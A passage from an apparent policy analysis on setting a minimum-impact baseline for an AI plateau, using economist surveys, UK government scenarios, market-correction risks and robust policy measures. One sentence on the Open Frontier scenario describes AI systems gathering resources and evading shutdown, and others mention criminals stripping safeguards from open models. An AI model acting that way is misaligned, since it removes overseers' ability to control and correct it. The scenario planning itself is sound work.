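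| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The economists disagreed widely about the probability of slow progress. A quarter of them put it at 16.8% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. Opinion may also have been shifting. When the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to its standing panel in February 2026, near the end of the main survey, the median economist gave slow progress only 25%. The panel's economic forecasts were much the same as the main survey's.

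The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed the survey and 121 met the criteria for the final sample. The sample may not be representative, because people who spend eight hours on a questionnaire about AI may think differently from their colleagues. To reduce any bias, the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which made little difference to the main results.

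The next table gives economists' median forecasts for 2030. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. The growth rates are yearly averages over five years.

| US outcome | Recent level | Slow | Overall forecast | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Total factor productivity growth | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
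| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Unemployment | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Share of electricity used by AI | 1.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

Even in the slow scenario, economists expect the share of working hours assisted by AI to more than double between 2024 and 2030. They expect it to reach 25% by 2050, but the scenario describes AI only up to 2030, so some of the later increase could come from better AI. In the same scenario, they expect national total factor productivity growth to barely change, staying at its current 1.0% a year in the late 2020s and reaching 1.1% in the late 2040s.

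Their main reason was that technology spreads slowly. Many compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, an ageing population and declining immigration.

Those other pressures make it risky to read the growth figures as effects of AI. Under slow progress, GDP grows by 2.0% a year in both periods, less than the recent 2.4%. A useful assistant is unlikely to have slowed the economy, so the forecast must reflect much besides AI. The difference between the slow and overall forecasts is more informative. It is half a percentage point a year, which over five years would leave the economy about 2.5% smaller under slow progress than in the overall forecast, and a finance ministry would notice that in its tax receipts.

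### A worked example: the labour force

The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who either have a job or are looking for one. For 2030, economists expect 61.5% under slow progress, 61.0% overall and 59.3% under rapid progress. The US has about 270 million adults outside the armed forces and institutions, so each percentage point represents 2.7 million people. The gaps are therefore:

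- slow progress against the overall forecast: 0.5 points, or about 1.35 million people;
- slow against rapid progress: 2.2 points, or about 5.9 million people.

The paper's text and detailed table both give 59.3% for rapid progress, and the text states the second gap as 2.2 points, so 59.3% is the better figure. One chart in the paper and Karger and colleagues' summary give 59.1%, and using that figure would raise the gap to about 6.5 million. The chart covers 60 economists and the table 63, which may explain the difference.

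The middle half of the economists' slow-progress forecasts ran from 60.0% to 62.4%, a spread almost five times as wide as the smaller gap. A planner can say that economists expect slightly fewer people in the labour force if AI advances faster, but the forecasts vary too much to justify budgeting for exactly 1.35 million fewer.

Both gaps measure how much further participation could fall if AI improved faster than in the slow scenario. The impact floor requires a different number, the effect AI would have within the slow scenario itself. Karger and colleagues don't estimate this, and the way they attribute job losses to AI could easily mislead a planner looking for it.

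The researchers start from a participation rate of 62% in February 2026. Economists expect it to fall by 7 points, to 55.0%, by 2050 if progress is rapid, and by 2.8 points, to 59.2%, if it is slow. The researchers assume that ageing and other causes unrelated to AI explain the smaller fall, and they attribute the remaining 4.2 points of the larger fall to AI. That comes to about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million because the calculation is imprecise.

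The slow scenario stands in here for a world with almost no effect from AI. The researchers say that in this scenario "AI-driven displacement considerations are likely to be minimal", and they call the comparison a simplification. It is reasonable for their purpose, because if AI does push some people out of work under slow progress, the estimate for rapid progress is merely too low.

A minimum-impact estimate needs a different subtraction:

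impact under slow progress = participation with no further spread of AI − participation under slow progress

Nobody in the survey forecast the first of these two rates. If a planner uses the slow-progress rate in its place, as the researchers in effect did, the estimate will be zero whatever AI does to jobs. The planner might then report an assumption as a finding.

Suppose instead that participation in 2050 would be 59.7% if AI spread no further. Slow progress would then lower participation by half a percentage point, or 1.35 million people. The reduction under rapid progress would grow from 4.2 points to 4.7, or about 12.7 million people. The 59.7% is invented to show that a small error in the comparison could hide the entire impact floor while changing the rapid-progress estimate by only about a tenth.

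Official projections don't solve the problem either. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for Congress, expects participation to average 62.4% from 2025 to 2029. That is 0.9 points above the economists' slow-progress forecast for 2030, but planners can't assume the difference is the effect of AI. The office may expect more immigration or later retirement than the economists do, and a five-year average isn't comparable with a forecast for a single later year. It would be better to ask the same people for both forecasts, one with AI spreading under the plateau and one with AI use held at its present level.

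Participation may also be the wrong outcome to measure. A translator who loses a job to AI and finds worse-paid work in a shop stays in the labour force, so the participation rate doesn't change. A ministry that runs job centres would do better to estimate how many people lose jobs or change occupation, while a pensions ministry might care more about participation.

### Why a low estimate isn't automatically a plateau estimate

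A planner without a suitable comparison might turn to published estimates of how much AI will raise productivity, and take the lowest. The best known is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which puts the gain at 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The basic arithmetic behind estimates of this kind is short:

productivity gain = share of output affected × average saving on that output

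According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu limits the share of output that AI affects to about 5%. A total gain of 0.71% then implies an average saving of about 14%. The total gain is small mainly because the affected share is small. If AI affected 15% of output with the same average saving, the gain would be about 2.1%.

Acemoglu keeps the share small by separating easy tasks from hard ones. An easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has clear steps and a result anyone can check. In a hard task, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough, the right answer depends on the circumstances and may not be obvious even afterwards. Acemoglu expects AI to contribute little to hard tasks, which make up much of health care, education and the skilled trades. Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach growth of 18% a year, sees difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to gradually handle harder tasks.

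Acemoglu's assumption resembles a plateau, but it concerns AI in 2024 and the near future after it. AI in December 2026 can do much more, so a plateau that starts now would begin from a higher level of capability. To apply the method to such a plateau, a planner would have to re-estimate which tasks today's AI can do, how much it saves on them and how many firms will use it by 2030.

Alexander Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives a low estimate for another reason. Karger and colleagues report that it projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, or roughly 0.15 percentage points a year for the first decade and 0.05 a year after that. Economists call this a level effect, in which a technology makes the economy permanently more productive but growth then returns almost to its old rate. The projection also covers only generative AI, which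 leaves out much of robotics. A technology can keep improving while its contribution to growth falls, so the fading growth does not imply that AI itself had stopped improving.

An estimate can also be low because it assumes slow adoption. AI Frontiers reports that economists at the OECD expect AI to add only about 0.5% a year to productivity growth, because regulation, licensing and liability slow its adoption. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5%, because it assumes firms will find ways around such obstacles if doing so is profitable. Either view could be right whether or not AI progress stalls.

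Estimates that assume fixed capability can also be high. Aghion and Bunel (2024) started from the tasks that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, could perform with extra software around it. Karger and colleagues summarise their results as gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure. The range depends on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can automate at a profit. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of new ideas.

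A planner could still use Acemoglu's estimate as a cautious floor for economic growth, but it would be a poor guide to how many people lose their jobs. On Acemoglu's account, workers whom AI displaces move into hard tasks where it helps little, so many could change jobs while national productivity barely rose. None of these estimates covers cyberattacks, because they measure productivity, which doesn't rise when criminals hack more hospitals.

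### Disagreement about effects and about pace

If experts disagreed mainly about how fast AI will improve, assuming a plateau would settle most of their argument. Cunningham (2025) took this view of the economic debate, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", but Karger and colleagues tested it and reached the opposite conclusion.

For several outcomes, they had asked respondents for a low, a middle and a high forecast, both overall and under rapid progress. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and combined the distributions. They then calculated the variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and divided it by source. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, the shares were:

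- 78.7% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario;
- 16.1% from disagreement *between* economists about growth within a scenario;
- 4.9% from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur;
- 0.3% from disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur.

Disagreement about effects therefore contributed about fifty times as much as disagreement about pace. For labour force participation in 2050, the shares were 39.7% for effects and 0.2% for pace. Pace matters so little partly because economists don't expect it to change growth much. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 range only from 2.0% under slow progress to 3.3% under rapid progress, and many economists gave wide ranges within a single scenario.

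The result is weaker evidence about a plateau than it first appears. Because the researchers collected low and high forecasts only for rapid progress and overall, they had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario. Two economists who agree about the effects of AI but disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate would therefore appear to disagree about the effects. The scenarios also combine software with robots, so people may have pictured different technologies for the same scenario. The researchers think this mattered little, because those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

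Still, ruling out rapid progress leaves planners with most of the original uncertainty about the economy. The standard deviation of economists' combined forecasts for GDP growth in 2030 falls only from 1.49 to 1.36 percentage points. The slow-progress medians also represent the middle of expert opinion. For example, half of the economists expected AI to assist with 8% or less of working hours in 2030 under slow progress, so a planner who wants a floor has to choose a lower figure, unless new measurements show that AI use has already passed 8%.

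## Checking that the slowest scenario is really the lower bound

Every estimate so far assumes that the slowest progress brings the smallest impact. That is plausible for AI use, since people rarely use a tool less because it has improved. It is less obvious for cyberattacks, because better AI also helps defenders, or for the economy, because a stall could hurt companies that have borrowed against future sales.

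### The assumption behind the floor

An impact floor follows from a capability floor only if this inequality holds:

impact(*c₂*, *z*) ≥ impact(*c₁*, *z*) whenever *c₂* ≥ *c₁*

Here *impact* means the size of one stated harm at a stated date, such as the number of successful attacks on hospitals in 2030. The capability of AI in the plateau scenario is *c₁*, and *c₂* is any higher capability. *z* stands for everything else that affects the outcome, such as how many people use AI, who can get the best models, how much hospitals spend on security, and the state of the economy. The relation between capability and harm is called monotonic if the harm never shrinks as capability rises.

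Cyberattacks could break this rule. The harm to hospitals depends on two numbers:

successful attacks = attempts × share that succeed

The figures in this example are invented. If AI progress froze, cheap copies of today's models might lead criminals to attempt 1,300 attacks on hospitals in 2030, of which 10% might succeed, giving 130 successful attacks. If AI kept improving, criminals might attempt 2,000, but suppliers might also have removed so many flaws from hospital software that only 5% succeed, giving 100. Better AI reduces the number of successful attacks whenever the success rate falls by a larger factor than the number of attempts grows.

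A floor can fail even if the inequality holds, because the inequality compares futures with the same *z*, and a stall could change *z*. Lenders might cut off credit, for example, or open-weight developers might catch up with the leaders. A planner who wants to call the plateau a lower bound needs a stronger condition:

impact(*c₁*, *z₁*) ≤ impact(*c*, *z*) for every credible combination of *c* and *z*

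The new term, *z₁*, stands for the conditions that go with the plateau. In words, no credible future, however fast AI advances in it, has less of this harm than the plateau.

### Two UK futures with the same AI

The UK scenarios can be used to check whether the slowest one has the least impact, because the Government Office for Science scores each one from 1 to 5 on six factors. A high score means less harm for security but more harm for job displacement.

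| Scenario | Capability | Access to models | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe almost identical AI but very different harms. In Slow Burn, criminals and hostile states use AI for frequent cyberattacks, but defenders generally keep up. In Open Frontier, AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers frequently disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, and some of these systems have gathered resources and evaded shutdown.

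The scenarios also differ in job losses and in how fast firms adopt AI. In Slow Burn, only the most junior and routine roles are affected, and some firms merely hire fewer people for them. In Open Frontier, many technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. In Slow Burn, firms adopt AI about as fast as they once adopted electricity, while in Open Frontier they adopt it about as fast as they did the internet.

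Open-weight models explain much of the gap. In Open Frontier, a chip shortage pushes businesses towards open models that need less computing power. Businesses can adapt these models at little cost, which speeds up adoption and therefore job losses. Criminals can also adapt them by removing the safeguards, and what they do next is hard to monitor.

Open models don't explain all of it, though, because they also gain ground on closed ones in Slow Burn. The two scenarios also rest on different assumptions about defence. In Slow Burn, people use AI to find and fix flaws and to write new software with far fewer of them. The AI in Open Frontier is just as good at cybersecurity, yet attackers generally stay ahead. A planner who picks one of these scenarios is therefore also assuming something about how well defenders will use their tools.

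A department that says it is planning for "the slow scenario" could mean either. Of the two, only Slow Burn could serve as a floor, since every harm in the table is milder there than in the other. The office says Slow Burn has the lowest plausible adoption for 2030, and it has the lowest job displacement of the five scenarios. But security is best in Augmented Growth, where AI is considerably more capable and defensive AI stops most large-scale threats. Augmented Growth also has less job displacement than Open Frontier, because people still oversee most tasks and firms use AI mainly to produce more.

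None of this disproves the inequality, because no two UK scenarios differ only in capability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of better AI. Augmented Growth, for instance, has much more international cooperation than either slow scenario, which could account for its security score. The scores are also judgements by writers who wanted contrasting futures, not measurements. But the comparison does show that planners can't assume the scenario with the slowest AI has the smallest impact on every outcome.

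The office also gives reasons why capability and *z* might be related. Slower progress may help open-weight developers catch up, which would make a plateau more dangerous because open models are harder to regulate. But safety measures tend to lag behind capability, and the lag may grow as AI improves faster, so a plateau could also be safer. The office doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

### Harms that a stall could make worse

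**A market correction.** AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres and counting on future sales to repay the money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks the financing is making stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than twice last year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also estimates that these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. It warns that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations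 of AI revenue, and a plateau would give investors a good reason to do so.

AI shares had already fallen sharply that autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq dropped 5.5%, closing 11.9% below its October record, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2% during the day, and that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record. The Nasdaq lost another 2.4% on 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter.

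Investors were worried about borrowing costs, overpriced shares, weak returns and the chance that governments would pause data centre construction after the Democrats won the US midterm elections, even though AI kept improving throughout these months. A correction can therefore happen in any scenario, and a planner should attribute to the plateau only the extra risk it adds. A correction could also cause a plateau. Reuters reports that UBS, a bank, estimates that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data centre capacity the US expects to add in 2028.

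The damage is hard to predict. In Slow Burn, the correction reduces credit and business investment, and many start-ups collapse, but Britain avoids a recession. The Government Office for Science considers a crash on the scale of 2008 unlikely, partly because AI companies have often paid for their investment out of past profits. It bases this on a 2024 analysis, but the companies have borrowed heavily since. Still, the Bank of England found that recent falls had spread little to other markets and that the UK financial system had withstood them.

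Of the five UK scenarios, only the two slow ones include a correction in 2028. For a financial regulator, the slow scenarios are therefore the more severe end of the range on this risk.

In both slow scenarios, investment cuts also constrain AI safety research, because AI companies fund some of it themselves. Meanwhile, people would keep using AI systems with unsolved faults, and more firms would adopt them each year. A stall would let researchers study the same models for years instead of starting again with each release, but any improvement in safety would depend on enough of them keeping their jobs.

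If AI stops improving, attackers' and defenders' tools both stay as they are, and the balance between them depends on which side has further to go in adopting existing models. Attacks would increase as more criminals took up these models, but software suppliers could use them to find and fix flaws. If most did, attackers would gradually run out of flaws that their tools could find. A hospital with old equipment that nobody updates would benefit little.

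Some planners may be counting on better defensive tools that would never arrive during a plateau. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, including an ending called Decentralised Mayhem. In that ending, automated attacks overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments from late 2027. In mid-2028, AI companies release more powerful models that specialise in cyber defence, and threatened small businesses have to pay for them. Progress has already resumed by then. If it hadn't, businesses would have had to make do with their existing tools.

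The Government Office for Science reports that AI is expected to become the main source of continued productivity growth in the UK. A finance ministry that builds this growth into its budget will face a shortfall if the growth doesn't come. If slow progress left the economy 2.5% smaller than planned after five years, as Karger and colleagues' survey implies for the US, a government that collects 40% of output in tax would have annual receipts about 1% of GDP below plan.

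Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in November that AI investment was helping the British economy hold up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A stall in AI progress could remove that support and the expected productivity gains at the same time. The Bank of England also says that rising public debt around the world is leaving governments less able to respond to shocks.

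A ministry can protect itself by not counting on the growth. Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says* reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee saw "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains". The loss is also measured against a plan, whereas the impact floor measures harm against a world in which AI spreads no further. A country could be richer because of AI and still collect less tax than it expected. Faster scenarios can also strain public finances. In Transformation Economy, income tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises because so many people have lost their jobs.

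### When progress resumes after a lull

The Government Office for Science warns that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be "surprised" by a sudden breakthrough later. In the Slow Burn scenario, developers keep looking for new designs that could overcome the limits of current systems. If they find one in the 2030s, organisations may have used the extra time to prepare, or they may be unprepared. The office also thinks slow progress makes a rival more likely to overtake the US in AI, which could matter a great deal if the rival then makes the breakthrough.

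Leicht (2024) explains in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* how a lull could leave a country less prepared. Without alarming new systems in the news, politicians may lose interest in regulation, while industry presses them to remove rules to restart progress. People who had predicted rapidly growing dangers would seem to have raised a false alarm. Officials might then ignore their next warning, even if it was right.

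At the same time, the conditions for a sudden advance could build up. Chips might keep getting cheaper, so the next successful design would have far more computing power available. Leicht asks readers to imagine that developers had invented today's language models when computing was 100 times more cost-efficient. The models would have improved much faster, and governments would have had much less time to respond. AI would also have spread into more firms and services during the lull. Few people depended on the first chatbots when they made mistakes, but a new generation could go straight into systems that hospitals and banks already use, where its early faults would do more damage.

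In Decentralised Mayhem, policymakers largely overlook the breakthrough that ends the plateau. An open-weight developer matches it four months later, and by December 2027 outsiders have removed the model's safeguards, which sets off automated attacks. This ending illustrates how little warning a government might get when a plateau ends. It can't be used to judge how harmful a plateau itself would be, because the AI has improved by the time of the attacks.

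AI has advanced rapidly since Leicht wrote, so these arguments have not had a real test. They also depend on why progress stalls. If a war destroyed chip factories, computing power would not accumulate as Leicht describes. Most of the harm would come after the plateau, so it may fall outside a plan that ends in 2030. That harm still matters to any decision with longer effects, such as closing a team of specialists that would take years to rebuild.

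### A separate floor for each outcome

Supporters of the method can accept all this and change how they set the floor. They can take each outcome separately and use its mildest credible case, whether AI advances slowly or quickly in that future:

floor for one outcome = lowest impact on that outcome in any credible future

With the UK scenarios, a planner would take adoption and job displacement from Slow Burn and security from Augmented Growth. For financial losses from a correction, they would use one of the faster scenarios and set the lower bound at zero. The result is a lower bound for the futures considered, whether or not harm rises steadily with capability. People who disagree about the pace of AI, or about whether AI favours attackers, can still accept it.

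The drawback is that the combined floor describes a future that could not happen. The Government Office for Science checks its own scenarios for this problem. For its first set, it took two possible outcomes for each of five factors, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against the others, discarded the combinations that made no sense and kept 13, from which experts chose five. A planner who combines the mildest parts of different scenarios loses the consistency this check provides. For example, the office expects firms to give secure AI more freedom to act, and so to replace more workers with it, which makes excellent security hard to reconcile with very low job displacement.

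This matters most when somebody adds the floors up. Suppose a treasury has to cover cyber losses and support for people who lose their jobs, and considers two futures (the costs are invented, in millions of pounds):

| | Cyber losses | Job support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Future B | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Mildest case for each outcome | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The treasury would set aside £50 million, although even the cheaper future costs £70 million. It should add up the departments' costs within each future and then take the lowest total. Individual departments can still use £20 million and £30 million as their own floors, as long as nobody treats the sum as the floor for the whole government.

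A combined floor also hides harms that make each other worse. In Open Frontier, a market correction and frequent cyberattacks both come in the late 2020s, so a hospital's security supplier could go bankrupt when the hospital most needs it. A plan that takes its financial conditions from one future and its attacks from another would not account for that possibility.

The floor also depends on which mild scenarios count as credible. A planner who accepted every imaginable future in which a given harm disappears would end up with floors of zero. A mild scenario should therefore have a plausible mechanism and some evidence that it could work by the date in question. It also can't depend on the government's own response. Augmented Growth may not meet this condition, because its security relies partly on safety standards agreed by allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which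 the UK belongs. A UK department that took its floor from this scenario might be assuming a policy that its own government would have to adopt.

### A test for each outcome

A planner can check each outcome with five steps:

1. Write down the outcome, the date, and whether the figure is for one year or the whole period. Augmented Growth is very secure by 2030, but only after dangerous incidents have prompted better safety work, so its total harm up to 2030 may not be the lowest.
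2. Ask whether better AI could reduce this harm if nothing else changed.
3. Ask whether a stall could cause the harm or make it worse.
4. If either answer is yes, look for a milder case in futures with faster progress. Remove anything that depends on the government's own response, and use the lowest figure that remains.
5. If anyone will add the figure to others, calculate the total within each future first.

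For the hospital official, the answer at steps 2 and 3 is yes, because better AI could help suppliers remove flaws and a stall could delay better defences. At step 4 the official looks at Augmented Growth, leaves out the international standards, and keeps only the possibility that suppliers use better AI to produce safer software. In the invented example, that future had 100 successful attacks in 2030 and the freeze had 130. If the official finds the safer software credible, the floor is 100. The estimate for a stall is still 130, but the official can't present it as the minimum number hospitals will face.

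## Deriving the minimum response

The hospital official can now use the minimum-impact baseline to choose measures. One candidate is a fund that pays hospitals to install security updates within days instead of months. It belongs in the minimum response only if it would be worth its cost even if AI stopped improving. This test is attractive because people who disagree about AI timelines may all be able to accept the measures that pass it.

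### Why people with different timelines could agree

The argument has five steps:

1. In the plateau, the fund prevents more damage than it costs.
2. In every faster scenario, the fund is worth at least as much as in the plateau.
3. The fund is therefore worth its cost in every scenario.
4. Its average value is then positive, whatever probability someone gives to each scenario.
5. People who disagree only about those probabilities all have the same reason to support it.

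Suppose *v*(*s*) is the fund's benefit minus its cost in scenario *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the probability that someone gives to that scenario. Then:

average value = sum of *p*(*s*) × *v*(*s*) ≥ *v*(plateau) > 0

This holds for any set of probabilities because they add up to 1 and no scenario has a lower value than the plateau, so the fund dominates doing nothing.

Step 2 is stricter than necessary. Everyone could still accept the fund if it lost some of its value as AI advanced, provided it never cost more than it was worth. But the strict version saves work, because the official has to estimate the fund's cost only once, in the plateau, and then argue that better AI would not make it less useful. Faster AI progress could make software safer and lead to fewer successful attacks than in the plateau, so the official should also check that the fund would be worth its cost with fewer attacks to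 prevent.

The argument settles only disagreements about the pace of AI progress. Two advisers who expect the same AI capabilities in 2030 may still disagree about whether faster updates stop many attacks. This is a serious limit for economic measures, since Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree far more about AI's effects than about its pace.

People with opposite timelines have looked for common ground at least once. Three of the *AI 2027* team wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI's effects to be gradual, like those of earlier technologies. In the abstract, Kapoor and colleagues report that the two sides' near-term expectations and policy priorities largely converge. But part of that agreement rested on a shared forecast that, unless strong AGI arrived first, AI would remain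 unsuitable until at least 2029 for work that demands very high reliability. Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* team, now thinks 2027 will probably bring AI that outperforms the best human researchers in its field. Agreement based on shared near-term expectations can break down when one side changes its mind, so agreement based on measures that help at any pace of AI progress should last longer.

### Four conditions, and how each can fail

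*The measure has to be worthwhile in the plateau.* A federal job guarantee probably isn't. Karger and colleagues described a programme that would offer any adult a job paying at least $15 an hour. Economists expected it to raise labour force participation by 1 percentage point but add nothing to GDP growth, and 56.8% opposed it. Many thought it would move people into less productive work. A few argued that it could help growth under rapid progress, when employers might need far fewer people. That may make the programme a good idea for that future, but it doesn't justify including it in a minimum response.

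*Its value must not fall as AI advances.* In the same survey, respondents expected a "Manhattan Project" that spent 0.4% of GDP a year on speeding up AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth overall, but only 0.2 under rapid progress. Some economists thought that public money would replace private money, or that extra spending would achieve less when AI was already advancing quickly. The project fails the strict condition, although it is still expected to raise growth under rapid progress.

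Security updates could fail more badly. Suppose a hospital fixes nine of the ten flaws in its network. That will usually stop attackers who can find only one or two flaws, but attackers who can find all ten will get in through the one that remains. The updates would then cost the same but prevent far fewer attacks.

*A measure in the minimum response must not block or crowd out something that faster progress would require.* For example, a government might have a dozen specialists who can test AI models for dangerous abilities. If it assigned them all to writing guidance for schools, the guidance might be useful at any pace of progress, but nobody would be free to test new models if AI advanced quickly. Similarly, a statute that gave all authority over AI to separate regulators for health, finance and transport might leave no one able to act on a general-purpose model that threatened all three.

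*The measure has to be in place in time.* Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time to be useful. Hospitals can start installing updates next month. But if a retraining law takes a year to pass and another to set up, and the courses last two years, the first graduates would look for work at the end of 2030. If AI could do most office work by 2028, the government would have paid for the courses and got little in return, so the law would be worth less under fast progress than in the plateau.

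### Robust and timeline-contingent measures

Sarma and colleagues divide policies into two kinds. One kind, robust measures, is worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods very different from today's. The robust measures they list for governments are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. These measures stay useful because they help governments understand and respond to AI whatever its design.

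Timeline-contingent measures make sense only if AI advances at a certain pace. Strict safety requirements in the near future, for example, are justified only if timelines are short. A ministry that waits to see what happens to jobs is also betting on timelines, in this case long ones, even if it considers waiting neutral.

A measure on the robust list must also pass the plateau test before it goes into the minimum response. Sarma and colleagues define the list using three futures, and transformative AI arrives in all of them. A measure could therefore be worthwhile in 2030 and in 2050 but still waste money if AI stalled for good.

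The table sorts eight measures this way. The verdicts are judgements, and a ministry would still have to estimate what each measure would cost in its own country.

| Measure | In a plateau | If AI advances faster | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster security updates in hospitals | Useful against tools that criminals already have | More attacks to stop, but updates alone may stop a smaller share | Robust, if still worth the cost against better attackers |
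| Government capacity to test AI | Existing models spread to new uses | New models need testing before release | Robust, though a plateau justifies only a small team |
| Rules for AI in particular sectors | Useful as adoption grows | Rules about methods go out of date | Robust if they regulate results |
| Wage insurance | Good evidence from past job losses | Helps less if there are few new jobs | Probably robust |
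| Higher unemployment benefits | Protect incomes, with little effect on output | More claims and possibly less revenue | Depends on the value placed on secure incomes |
| Retraining | Poor record, except perhaps apprenticeships | More people need it, but skills may go out of date | Unproven |
| Power to halt AI development | Almost nothing to halt | Could be vital | Timeline-contingent |
| Universal basic income | Expensive, and fewer people work | May be needed if wages collapse | Timeline-contingent |

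The number of people needed to test AI models depends on how quickly the models improve. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, so governments need access to new models before release. In a freeze, no more capable models would appear, and testers would examine new uses of old ones. That work might justify 20 people, while rapid progress might require 200. A planner can include the 20 in the minimum response, and should hire people who could train the additional staff if progress is rapid.

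The wording of sector rules matters more than their scale. A rule requiring a doctor to check every scan protects patients as long as the doctor catches mistakes that AI misses. If AI became so accurate that doctors' corrections introduced more errors than they removed, the same rule would harm patients. A rule that sets a maximum error rate and lets hospitals decide how to meet it would still work.

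Emergency powers should also be considered separately. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a framework that includes government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. That could be useful in a plateau, since a company might put an existing model in charge of something the model can't safely run. A power to stop companies from developing more capable models would have almost no use in that scenario. A planner who treats the two powers as one measure might reject both, or accept both when only the power over deployments is likely to be useful.

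### Unemployment insurance and wage insurance

The survey by Karger and colleagues covers an expanded form of unemployment insurance. Workers who lose jobs in industries at high risk of automation would receive 75% of their previous salary for up to 18 months. If they then took a lower-paying job, the government would cover half the difference for up to two years. To fund this, employers' payroll tax on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay would rise from 6% to 15%, an increase of at most $630 per worker.

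The median economist expected no effect on GDP growth or participation, either overall or under rapid progress, but 62.3% supported the policy. Some valued it as a way to stabilise society, which growth and participation don't measure. Others thought it would help people find suitable jobs but also let them search for longer, so the effects would roughly cancel out. The policy could therefore belong in a minimum response even if it has no effect on growth. The ministry has to decide how much it would pay to keep laid-off workers from losing their homes.

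Wage insurance, the top-up for lower-paid jobs, has better evidence. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied it in a US programme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade, comparing people just on either side of an eligibility cut-off. According to Karger and colleagues, it shortened unemployment by an average of 1.26 quarters, or nearly four months, and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. It also paid for itself once the researchers counted its wider effects on public finances. These results did not depend on AI, so they are good evidence for a plateau.

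It is weaker evidence about what would work under rapid progress. Wage insurance pays people only when they find a new job, and it covers its own cost only if enough of them do. If comparable jobs disappeared, few displaced workers would claim it, and the government would need another way to support the rest. The higher benefits would have the opposite problem, because claims would rise while a smaller workforce paid less payroll tax.

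### Retraining

Retraining is the most popular of the six policies in the survey, which makes it a good test of the method. Karger and colleagues described a generous version in which unemployed people leaving high-risk industries would get up to $25,000 a year for courses, for up to two years, along with career advice and up to $5,000 to move house. People still working in those industries could spend half their hours training at 90% of their usual pay. A payroll tax of 0.5%, split between workers and employers, would fund the program.

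Among economists, 71.8% supported the policy, 19.9% opposed it and 8.3% were unsure. Their median forecasts of its effect in 2030 were:

| | Overall forecast | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | +0.5 points | +1 point |
| Annual GDP growth | +0.1 points | +0.2 points |

People are likely to quote the extra percentage point of participation. In their summary, Karger and colleagues translate it into about 2.76 million more people in the labour force. But this figure is conditional on rapid progress, which economists gave a 14% chance. Without that condition, the effect is half as large, or about 1.4 million people.

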